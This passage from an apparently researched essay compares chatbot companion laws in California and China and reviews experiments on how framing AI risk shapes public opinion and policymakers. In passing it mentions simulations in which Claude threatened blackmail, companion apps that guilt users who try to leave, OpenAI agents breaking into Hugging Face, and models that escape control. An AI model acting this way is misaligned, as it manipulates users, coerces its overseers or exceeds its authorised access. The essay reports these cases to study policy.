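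Xin thinks these laws treat AI as a neutral tool and its users as rational adults who can look after themselves, so the state steps in only in extreme cases. That fairly describes the final version of SB 243, but the deleted clauses show that California legislators had wanted to do more. Lobbying and a dispute over evidence narrowed the bill. California regulated capability risks as well as attachment to chatbots. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which includes provisions on models that escape control, two weeks before he signed SB 243.

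### China's Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on "anthropomorphic" AI services on 27 December and took comments for a month. On 10 April 2026, it and the agencies for economic planning, industry, policing and market regulation adopted the final Interim Measures, which came into force on 15 July.

According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, Li Qiangzhi, of a state research institute, explained the reasons for China's draft rules in an official commentary. He cited the American lawsuits against Character.AI, Italy's penalties against the companion app Replika, and the new laws in New York and California. The regulators wanted more AI companions as well as safer ones, and Li also cited a Chinese government plan that calls for faster development of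 companion AI and a "warmer" intelligent society.

The Measures cover services that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide the Chinese public with sustained emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support. The services can use text, images, sound or video. The Measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, unless they involve sustained emotional interaction.

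The Measures therefore apply according to the kind of relationship a service offers, whether or not it has a realistic face or body. Duan and colleagues argue that users can project more emotion onto a chatbot without a body because they can imagine whatever they like. China deals with realistic digital humans and humanoid robots in a separate draft regulation and a set of technical standards. The Measures thus target humanlike minds rather than the humanlike bodies usually feared in older stories.

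Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the duties of providers. They must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI and remind them to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user seems to be growing dependent, a pop-up must repeat that the content comes from a machine. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop at once. Xin cites a Harvard Business School study of companion apps that responded to goodbyes by trying to make users feel guilty or hinting at what they would miss. Providers also may not flatter users to the point of inducing dependence or make replacing social contact a goal of the service.

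If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must offer calming replies and encourage them to seek help. If a user clearly appears to be at risk of suicide or self-harm, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Every user must register their age and, where needed, a guardian or emergency contact.

Providers may not offer minors a virtual relative or partner. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other covered service. Providers must also build a "minor mode" with time limits and reminders of reality, which lets parents receive alerts, block characters and limit spending. The rules for older people are lighter, requiring providers to guide them towards healthy use, display risks prominently and respond quickly to requests for help.

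Companies must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial regulator when they launch it, add humanlike features, or change it substantially through new technology. They must also do so when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when it might threaten national security or the public interest. The assessment includes users' ages, how long they use the service, and how the provider handles emergencies. The numerical thresholds are based on the number of users, whereas rules on frontier models typically apply according to a system's capabilities or the computing power used to train it.

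### From draft to final text

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered services | Emotional interaction with a simulated personality | Only sustained emotional interaction, with a list of exclusions |
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed if a guardian consents | No virtual relatives or partners; consent for other services under 14 |
| Older people | No simulation of their relatives | No such ban |
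| Threats of suicide | A human operator takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and alerts a contact |
| Two hours of use | A reminder to pause | A reminder to watch the time |
| Training models on chats | Separate consent for any interaction data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Parents | Can have a child's chat history deleted | No such right |
| Fines | No amounts given | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000) |

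After the consultation, the agencies became stricter about children's virtual partners and more lenient on most points that would have cost companies money. Geopolitechs had warned that the consent rule would make it almost impossible to obtain chat data for training. It had also described how a parent could send an email and have a 16-year-old's years of conversations with a virtual companion erased. The final text no longer allows this. The agencies also dropped the ban on simulated relatives, which fits the official wish to promote companionship for the elderly, although a lonely widower may be as likely as a teenager to grow attached to a chatbot that imitates someone he has lost.

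The draft also included a general aim to prevent "abuse and loss of control", which the agencies replaced in the final version with a phrase about encouraging services to aim for the good. The original phrase probably referred to losing control of the industry, since the regulation covers chatbots that offer affection and nothing in the draft's other articles concerned systems that resist their operators. The change therefore probably doesn't support the steering claim, although it looks like the deletion that claim predicts.

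On the day the Measures came into force, Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reported recent announcements that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, the general-purpose assistants of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, were suspending their "agent" features. In Chinese apps, these are often custom characters that users set up themselves. Xinhua gave no reason for the suspensions, but the timing suggests that the companies wanted to avoid the risk that the features would count as sustained emotional interaction. If so, the Measures led to changes in products that they seem designed to exclude.

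China's fines can't have worried companies of that size, since New York could fine a company the Chinese maximum for two days of violations. But Chinese authorities can also order a company to shut a service down, and app stores must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before listing it.

### What the surveys found

Xinhua's report cited a survey by the China Youth and Children Research Center in which more than 20% of minors said they wanted to chat only with AI rather than real people. The centre questioned over 8,500 primary and secondary school students in seven regions between June and August 2025. *Large number of Chinese students using AI tools, nationwide survey finds* (Zou, 2026) also reports that 46.4% would rather talk to AI than to people when upset, 21% had felt anxious because of excessive use, and over 35% chatted with AI or told it their feelings.

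The sample is large, but the published results are hard to interpret. Zou reports that 71% of respondents used AI for homework but that only a little over 60% had ever used AI, so at least some of the percentages must refer to users alone. If the 46.4% figure does too, it represents fewer than three in ten of all the children. It also exceeds the share who confide in AI, so some children were probably describing what they might do. A child who has just quarrelled with a friend could easily agree with a statement about avoiding real people without having withdrawn from anyone.

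The survey covered AI in general, including homework tools that the Measures exclude, rather than companion chatbots specifically. It can't show whether chatbots make children lonely or lonely children seek out chatbots, and because it is evidence about children, it has no bearing on the two-hour reminder for adults. The state broadcaster CCTV had reported on the same survey in December 2025, three weeks before the draft. That report, Shuai, Ma and colleagues' *“AI带娃”靠谱吗?* (2025), included the finding, which Xinhua left out, that more than 60% of the minors felt AI had increased their interest in learning. The regulators could have seen these results while drafting, but Li's reasons came from lawsuits and foreign enforcement. The survey seems to have been used mainly to explain the rules to the public afterwards.

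American campaigners and journalists relied on a survey by Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. The organisation questioned 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. Reporters interpreted the results in opposite ways. Fox 29 put the comparison with human conversation in its headline, *31% of teens find AI chats “as satisfying or more satisfying”* (2025). NPR reported in *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025) that 80% put human friendships first and that about half distrusted the companions' information or advice. Common Sense Media recommended that nobody under 18 use AI companions.

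Company figures are even weaker evidence. Xin cites a 2025 report in which nearly 40% of young Chinese respondents used AI for emotional companionship every day and over 60% had a virtual partner or friend. The research arm of Soul, a social networking app, produced the report, whose respondents may well be unusually interested in online relationships.

These surveys measure how people use chatbots, or say they do, and provide little evidence of public demand for regulation. The closest American evidence is the Annenberg survey of summer 2026, in which most respondents expected AI to be bad for children's safety online. Both state laws were in force by then. The legislators were responding to the deaths of particular children, whose parents could describe what had happened. They were responding to what they presumed the public thought only insofar as any politician would expect voters to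 care.

### Do the rules reach too far?

By August 2026, American state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). In June, PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described states as filling a vacuum that Congress had left.

Members of Congress introduced several bills of their own. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. In June 2026 Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, which Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) presents as a response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. A bill from late July would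 bar features that foster emotional dependence or compulsive use in minors, according to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026). It would in effect revive the reward clause that California deleted in 2025. Two days after the July bill, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced another, on parental safeguards and romantic conversations with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The GUARD Act, the SAFE KIDS Act and the Kim–Husted bill each had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor.

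Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, urged lawmakers to avoid "moral panic". She argued that many bills copy measures that had failed on social media, such as age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans, and that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies without protecting children. She preferred transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Mullin (2026) of the EFF objected in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that a federal bill would impose a single idea of parenting on everyone.

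The word "panic" understates the evidence of harm, which includes documented suicides and court filings. But the privacy argument against age checks is strong, because a company has to check everyone to find the minors, and people tell companion chatbots things they would not want linked to an identity document. China's regulators accepted that privacy risk when they required users to register an age and an emergency contact.

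In *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (Legal Daily, 2026), the law professor Chen Zihan defended the Measures, arguing that a firm ban on virtual partners is justified for minors. For adults, she argued, the law should go no further than reminders, information and an easy way to leave, because forcing them to stop would be a well-meant overreach. She added that ordinary content rules miss harm that can build up over many conversations that are each acceptable. This is a better justification for the Measures than the survey. But it doesn't explain how a company should recognise dependence without watching its users closely, and Xin told an interviewer that the balance between autonomy and protection was unresolved.

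### Do they miss the danger?

Telling people that a chatbot is a machine may not do much good. Duan and colleagues expect disclosure to make emotional dependence significantly less likely, but offer no evidence. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that Setzer knew the character was not a real person and that a notice above every chat said the character's words were made up. The same doubt applies to Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Crisis response addresses the worst outcome more directly, but it depends on the software recognising a crisis.

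Dong and Wang think the Chinese rules miss some vulnerable people because they give special protection only by age. The man in the ChatGPT murder case, for example, was 56 and had a history of mental illness. Dong and Wang propose assessing users' risk before they use the most immersive features and repeating the assessment over time, with a right of appeal. They insist the assessment would not be a medical diagnosis and should not normally exclude anyone. Companies would still be collecting estimates of their customers' mental health, which seems hard to justify when Dong and Wang themselves complain that "emotional interaction" is too vague to show which services are covered.

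Industry influence is another weakness. McQue reported that technology companies, including Google, were helping to write state chatbot laws while seeking exemptions for some of their main products. Exempting general-purpose assistants would matter because Raine had been using one. Belli, a former Twitter researcher, pointed out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that current AI laws mostly let companies choose their own tests and publish the results without outside confirmation. Outsiders can study a social network through its public posts, but only the user and the company can see a private chat. The audits that California removed from SB 243 would have been one way to address this.

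None of these laws limits what a chatbot can do in the wider world. A companion chatbot that always disclosed that it was software and promptly suggested breaks would satisfy most of the American requirements even if it could help someone attack a computer network. Legislators could reasonably leave that danger to other statutes, as California did with SB 53. Congress had no similar law to rely on, because the White House accord on hacking and other severe risks was voluntary.

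## Experiments on framing, opinion and policymakers

Drafting histories show which passages officials cut, but not whether the European Parliament would have written a different resolution in 2016 if *The Terminator* had never been made. Researchers can test similar questions on a small scale by giving one group a humanlike or frightening account of AI and another group a plain one, then comparing their answers.

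The steering claim is true only if humanlike language changes what people think about AI, fear of one risk makes people neglect others, and what the public says reaches the people who write the rules. Researchers have tested these steps separately, with very different methods.

### From humanlike language to public views

The most direct test of wording is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026). Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans with no computer science training through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

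The team started with three neutral published explainers on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and three on recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. They edited each into two versions, one describing the AI in more humanlike language than the other. They counted language as humanlike if it used verbs we normally keep for people or presented the AI as acting by itself instead of as a tool someone uses. Where one version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

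A fifth group read unedited warnings: an overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which its model Claude threatened blackmail. After the researchers removed people who failed a reading test, 815 remained, 97 of them in the warning group.

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 7 in favour of no effect means the results were seven times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. They treated factors below 3 as inconclusive and factors above 10 as strong evidence.

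| Topic | Humanlike against plain wording | Before and after reading the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Humans losing control of AI | 7.14 for no effect | 1.47 for no change (inconclusive) |
| Whether testing can make AI safe | 7.96 for no effect | 36.87 for a change, towards less confidence |
| AI's overall effect on society | 8.21 for no effect | 147,324 for a change, towards a more negative view |
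| AI replacing human workers | 9.17 for no effect | 7.01 for no change |
| Blaming the AI itself for harm | 7.32 for no effect | 2.21 for no change (inconclusive) |

The evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will soon match human teachers. The warnings changed some opinions in a single reading session, so fixed opinions alone don't explain the lack of a wording effect.

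The result on loss of control is less solid than it appears in the table, because it combines two kinds of AI. The factor was 4.88 in favor of no effect for recommendation systems, but an inconclusive 1.94 for language models alone. Few people worry that a recommendation system will refuse to be switched off, so the language models are the case that matters here. The team also designed the analysis to detect shifts of about half a point on a five-point scale, so a much smaller shift could look like no effect.

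The design of the questionnaire may explain why the warnings appeared not to affect views on control. To avoid repetition, the researchers used different statements about control before and after the reading. Average agreement fell in every group, perhaps because the later statements were harder to agree with. It fell by between 0.29 and 0.75 points among people who read the neutral articles, but by only 0.14 among those who read the warnings. The published test compares the warning group with its own earlier answers, so it doesn't show that this group finished more worried about control than any other (3.07, against 2.44 to 2.88), although all five had started at about the same level. The warnings probably did raise concern about control, or at least stopped it from falling.

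Participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot in their own words, before and after the reading. Those who had read the warnings used more humanlike language the second time. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, although the factor they report, 2.671, is inconclusive on their own scale. If the effect is real, alarm about AI may lead people to talk about it as if it were a person, which reverses the order of events in the steering claim.

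Older studies also found that word choice had little effect. Young and Carpenter tested the name "killer robots", and Zhang and Dafoe compared "robots" with "AI".

Besides using humanlike verbs, writers who make AI sound human often say that it has goals of its own or can feel. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested how those two ideas affect people's reactions to AI in four experiments with 2,702 American adults. Most of the team work at the Sentience Institute, which ran the 2021–2023 polls on banning AI that can feel.

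Participants read about Corion, an imaginary AI office assistant. An autonomous version could turn itself on, and one day it dropped its calculations to read about wind. A sentient version felt "intense pleasure" at a cool breeze. Other participants read that Corion could do neither. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Finally, they answered questions about Corion's mind, how people should treat AI, whether AI in general is harmful, and whether to ban some advanced kinds of it.

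| Experiment | Participants | Effect on perceived harm from AI | Effect on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: autonomy | 254 | Autonomy raised it | None |
| 2: sentience | 256 | Sentience raised it | Sentience raised it |
| 3: both varied | 741 | Autonomy raised it; sentience did not | Autonomy had none; sentience lowered it |
| 4: both varied, without labels | 1,451 | Autonomy raised it; sentience did not | None |

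Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in every experiment, but the effect was small. It was about a quarter of a standard deviation in the first experiment, and in the last and largest, autonomy accounted for roughly 0.3% of the variation in people's answers. Sentience had a much larger effect on whether people saw a mind in Corion, and it usually made them more willing to treat AI fairly. This fits the difference between fear of a harmful autonomous machine, like the Terminator, and fear of a robot that wants rights.

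Neither description reliably changed what people wanted governments to do. People who thought AI harmful were more likely to favour bans, but making AI seem slightly more harmful didn't increase support for them. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the changing results for sentience may reflect the news after ChatGPT's release, or the labels in the third experiment, which presented autonomy and sentience as separate. Their policy questions covered bans on things like AI-enhanced humans, but not discrimination or disclosure, so we can't tell whether a reader alarmed by Corion would have become more concerned about fairness. An overworked assistant with an unfair boss may also invite more pity than a film villain does.

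Humanlike design could also make people less afraid. In Reani, He and Bao (2026), *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, 1,256 people asked a chatbot for investment advice. The researchers created eight versions by varying its picture (a computer or a human photo), its name ("David" or a code number) and its way of talking. A humanlike style of conversation had the largest effect on how human the chatbot seemed, the photo had a small effect, and the name had none. Participants then rated how much they trusted the adviser and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

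People who found the chatbot more humanlike trusted its competence more, and people who trusted its competence saw less risk. Reani and colleagues conclude that humanlike qualities make people see less risk by increasing their trust, especially among people who know little about finance.

That conclusion describes only one of two opposing tendencies in their data. Overall, people who found the chatbot more humanlike thought the investment slightly riskier, most clearly those who knew most about finance. The eight designs also made no detectable difference to trust when the researchers compared them directly. Trust was associated with each person's impression of humanlikeness, which the researchers couldn't assign at random, and people who already trusted the adviser may have found it more human for that reason. The risk was of losing money on an investment tip, which is very different from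 losing control of a machine. Still, if the result for novices holds up, it supports the academics at the 2010 robotics retreat, who worried more about machines charming people than about machines threatening them.

### From fear of one risk to neglect of others

The usual complaint about distraction is that fear of AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made this complaint under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In the steering claim, loss of control is the neglected risk instead. Both arguments assume that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another, so a test of that assumption bears on both.

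Experts have often assumed that popular culture distracts people from what AI can currently do. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, several experts said this. One pointed to the "wonderful stories" in books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, which make superintelligence easy to talk about, and added that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. These are opinions about the public, like those of the officials who expected a backlash against robots.

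*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the claim that talk of extinction distracts from real harms by creating hype and investment and giving technology executives a larger voice in the debate. It argues that each step needs evidence. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, in which case the talk didn't cause the investment. More investment also need not mean less attention to bias. The paper does accept that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could be a distraction, as could warnings that concern only imaginary future systems and play down present harms.

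The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in Britain and the United States. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described harms it is already causing, or stressed its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about different dangers.

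The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about present harms, which still concerned respondents much more. The University of Zurich's summary of the research, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, lists biased decisions and job losses among these harms. Gilardi concluded that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

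A sample this large would probably have detected a substantial distraction effect. But participants did not have to choose between risks, as a parliamentary committee must when it has a fixed number of meetings and a text of limited length. Many opinion polls with closed lists have shown that respondents can be very worried about everything. Freire and colleagues similarly say that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to regulators' agendas, research funding and the choice of experts. They also cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

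The experiments also don't test whether officials are embarrassed by the subject, the mechanism the steering claim relies on most. A test would need headlines that made the danger look ridiculous as well as headlines that made it look serious. Hoes and Gilardi's result is only indirect evidence against embarrassment, because being embarrassed by a subject is different from being distracted by it.

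Some campaigners now doubt that fear of extinction is much use even for arousing concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They think extinction is a poor message because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't see themselves in the story. They work for organisations that design campaigns or advise on policy, including the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, so they were testing the kind of messages used in their own work. Their study is about what mobilises people, and it doesn't show that those more easily mobilised over jobs have stopped caring about control of AI.

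Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen reported in *Science Communication* in 2025 that framing changes Americans' support for developing AI. Hou and colleagues cite that work as a reason for including warnings in their own experiment. But the steering claim is about which risks get regulated, and support for development doesn't measure that. A person who reads a frightening article and wants AI research to slow down has not said whether regulators should start with biased hiring software or with models that evade their developers.

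### From public talk to policymakers

Public fear can shape a law only if it reaches the people drafting it, directly or through their guesses about voters. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) looked for signs of this in the United States. It compared 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 articles in *The New York Times*, all from January 2017 to December 2019.

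He sorted them by keyword into three overlapping subjects. Innovation covered growth and business, competition covered rivalry with China and military power, and ethics covered bias, privacy, safety and similar concerns. He then checked whether Congress tweeted more about a subject in the same weeks that the public did. Two rising series will look related even if neither affects the other, so he used models that account for each series' trend and recent ups and downs.

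The table gives the change in Congress's tweets in a week when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large swing. The last column is the probability of seeing a relationship at least that strong if no relationship existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Subject | Congress's average tweets per week | Extra tweets when the public tweeted more | Increase | Probability if no relationship |
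|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Congress had much less influence on the public, with increases of between 1% and 3%. A second kind of model, which uses earlier weeks of all three series together to predict later ones, gave similar results, with the public accounting for 9% to 10% of the variation in Congress's tweeting about AI. Schiff concludes that the public draws legislators' attention to AI, but mainly when it talks about the economy.

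Meanwhile, the share of Congress's AI tweets that discussed ethics rose from almost none to about half in three years, but the public's share rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Tweets from ordinary people don't seem to have been what drew members of Congress towards ethics. Schiff offers two explanations for the weak link. Legislators may hear only the messages they already agree with, or the public may care more about what AI can do for the economy than about its ethical risks.

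The evidence against public influence on ethics is weaker than that summary makes it sound. Congress sent only about two tweets a week on the subject, so it is hard to tell a modest influence from chance, and the estimated 13% increase isn't trivial. People who use #AI are also an unrepresentative sample of the public, and Schiff notes that Twitter users tend to be younger, more educated and more often male than the population. A news story could also have prompted both the public and Congress to tweet in the same week.

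The larger difficulty for the steering claim is the list of keywords. Schiff's ethics category includes "fairness" and "transparency", but also "safe", "human control", "fear" and "threat", while "weapon" and "lethal" count as competition. A tweet about a killer robot could therefore land in either category, and a shift in Congress from worrying about control to worrying about bias would not show up. Schiff wasn't trying to test the steering claim, and his categories suit his own question. A test of the claim could start by splitting them.

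*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* describes an experiment in which Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, working with a think tank, emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. The emails came in six versions. Each contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and each presented AI as a matter of either economic and technological competition or ethics. Recipients could click through to further material or sign up for a webinar that December, and the researchers counted clicks, registrations and attendance.

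Compared with the background email, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. Ethical and competitive framings did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff wrote in a summary for a London School of Economics blog that this was true regardless of party. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more responsive, as were legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

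The steering claim requires that stories can get lawmakers' attention on a technical subject, and this experiment is the best evidence that they can. But the ethical story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error, and the competitive one was about the United States and China. Neither involved a machine that resembles a person. Clicking also didn't commit legislators to anything, and an assistant may well have done it for them. The experiment shows that a true story about a wrongful arrest can interest legislators in algorithmic bias. It doesn't show whether a story about a runaway robot would have interested them in controlling AI, put them off the subject, or sent them to the session on bias instead.

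Parliamentary speeches are closer to lawmaking than clicks are. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly, using automated language analysis and close reading. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, mostly because of debate about ethics and regulation.

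The surge in talk about ethics followed the arrival of the most humanlike AI that most people had ever used, but it is weak support for the steering claim because the four legislatures discussed AI differently. American politicians emphasised defence, Singaporeans linked AI to the economy and the workforce, Europeans concentrated on ethical governance, and the Swiss said little, mostly about regulation. People in all four places had access to the same chatbot and the same films, so differences in national interests and institutions explain the variation better than a shared fear does. Suter and colleagues did not connect what politicians said with measured public opinion, so their comparison can't show how much of the surge came from voters.

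### The weakest link, and a study nobody has run

The claim that fear of one risk leads to neglect of others has the least support. It is still unclear how humanlike wording affects worries about chatbots escaping control, and there is some evidence that public attention to AI carries over to Congress. By contrast, Hoes and Gilardi tested the neglect claim directly, with more participants than all the other opinion experiments here combined, and found that alarm about catastrophe doesn't displace concern about present harms. A defender of the steering claim would have to argue that the neglect occurred among officials rather than the public, and came from embarrassment rather than distraction. Floridi's remarks about Godzilla and the Four Horsemen suggest that some influential people did react this way, but nobody has measured how common the reaction was.

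The null result on wording has the same limit as Young and Carpenter's experiment on killer robots, because participants in both studies had already seen a lifetime of films and headlines. Hou and colleagues' participants spent an average of 38 minutes on the whole task and answered the final questions right after reading. Nearly nine in ten had already used a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that repeated exposure might matter and that small effects could add up across a large population.

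Researchers cannot run an experiment that controls which films people watch for forty years. They could get closer by interviewing the same people before and after a major film about AI, in countries where it opens on different dates, but that would capture only a few months of influence, not the effect of growing up with such films. The result might also go either way, since decades of films could have made people fear machines or made them so used to the idea that a real warning sounds like fiction.

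Researchers could test officials much more easily. Freire and colleagues conclude that the causal role of humanlike framing still needs investigation, and nobody seems to have randomised such framing among the people who write rules. Using the Schiffs' emails as a model, researchers could send legislators, their staff and civil servants the same short, accurate passage about systems that people might be unable to stop. Some would get it in plain technical language, and others with a reference to the Terminator and a description of the system as having a will of its own. Recipients would then choose one of four briefings, on discrimination, disclosure, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. Allowing only one choice would impose the limit on attention that questionnaires leave out.

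If officials dismiss what sounds like science fiction, more of those given the humanlike version should choose the briefing on discrimination. If they write public fears into law, more of them should choose the briefing on disclosure or loss of control. If the fears make no difference, the two groups should choose alike. The researchers should also ask each official how many voters they think are afraid of robots, and compare the answers with a poll taken in the same week, to see whether officials who overestimate the fear react to it more strongly.

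Even a clean result might not show how officials would have reacted in 2016, when a member of parliament could treat a machine escaping control as science fiction. An official who opens the email now has probably read about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and may not find the passage embarrassing.
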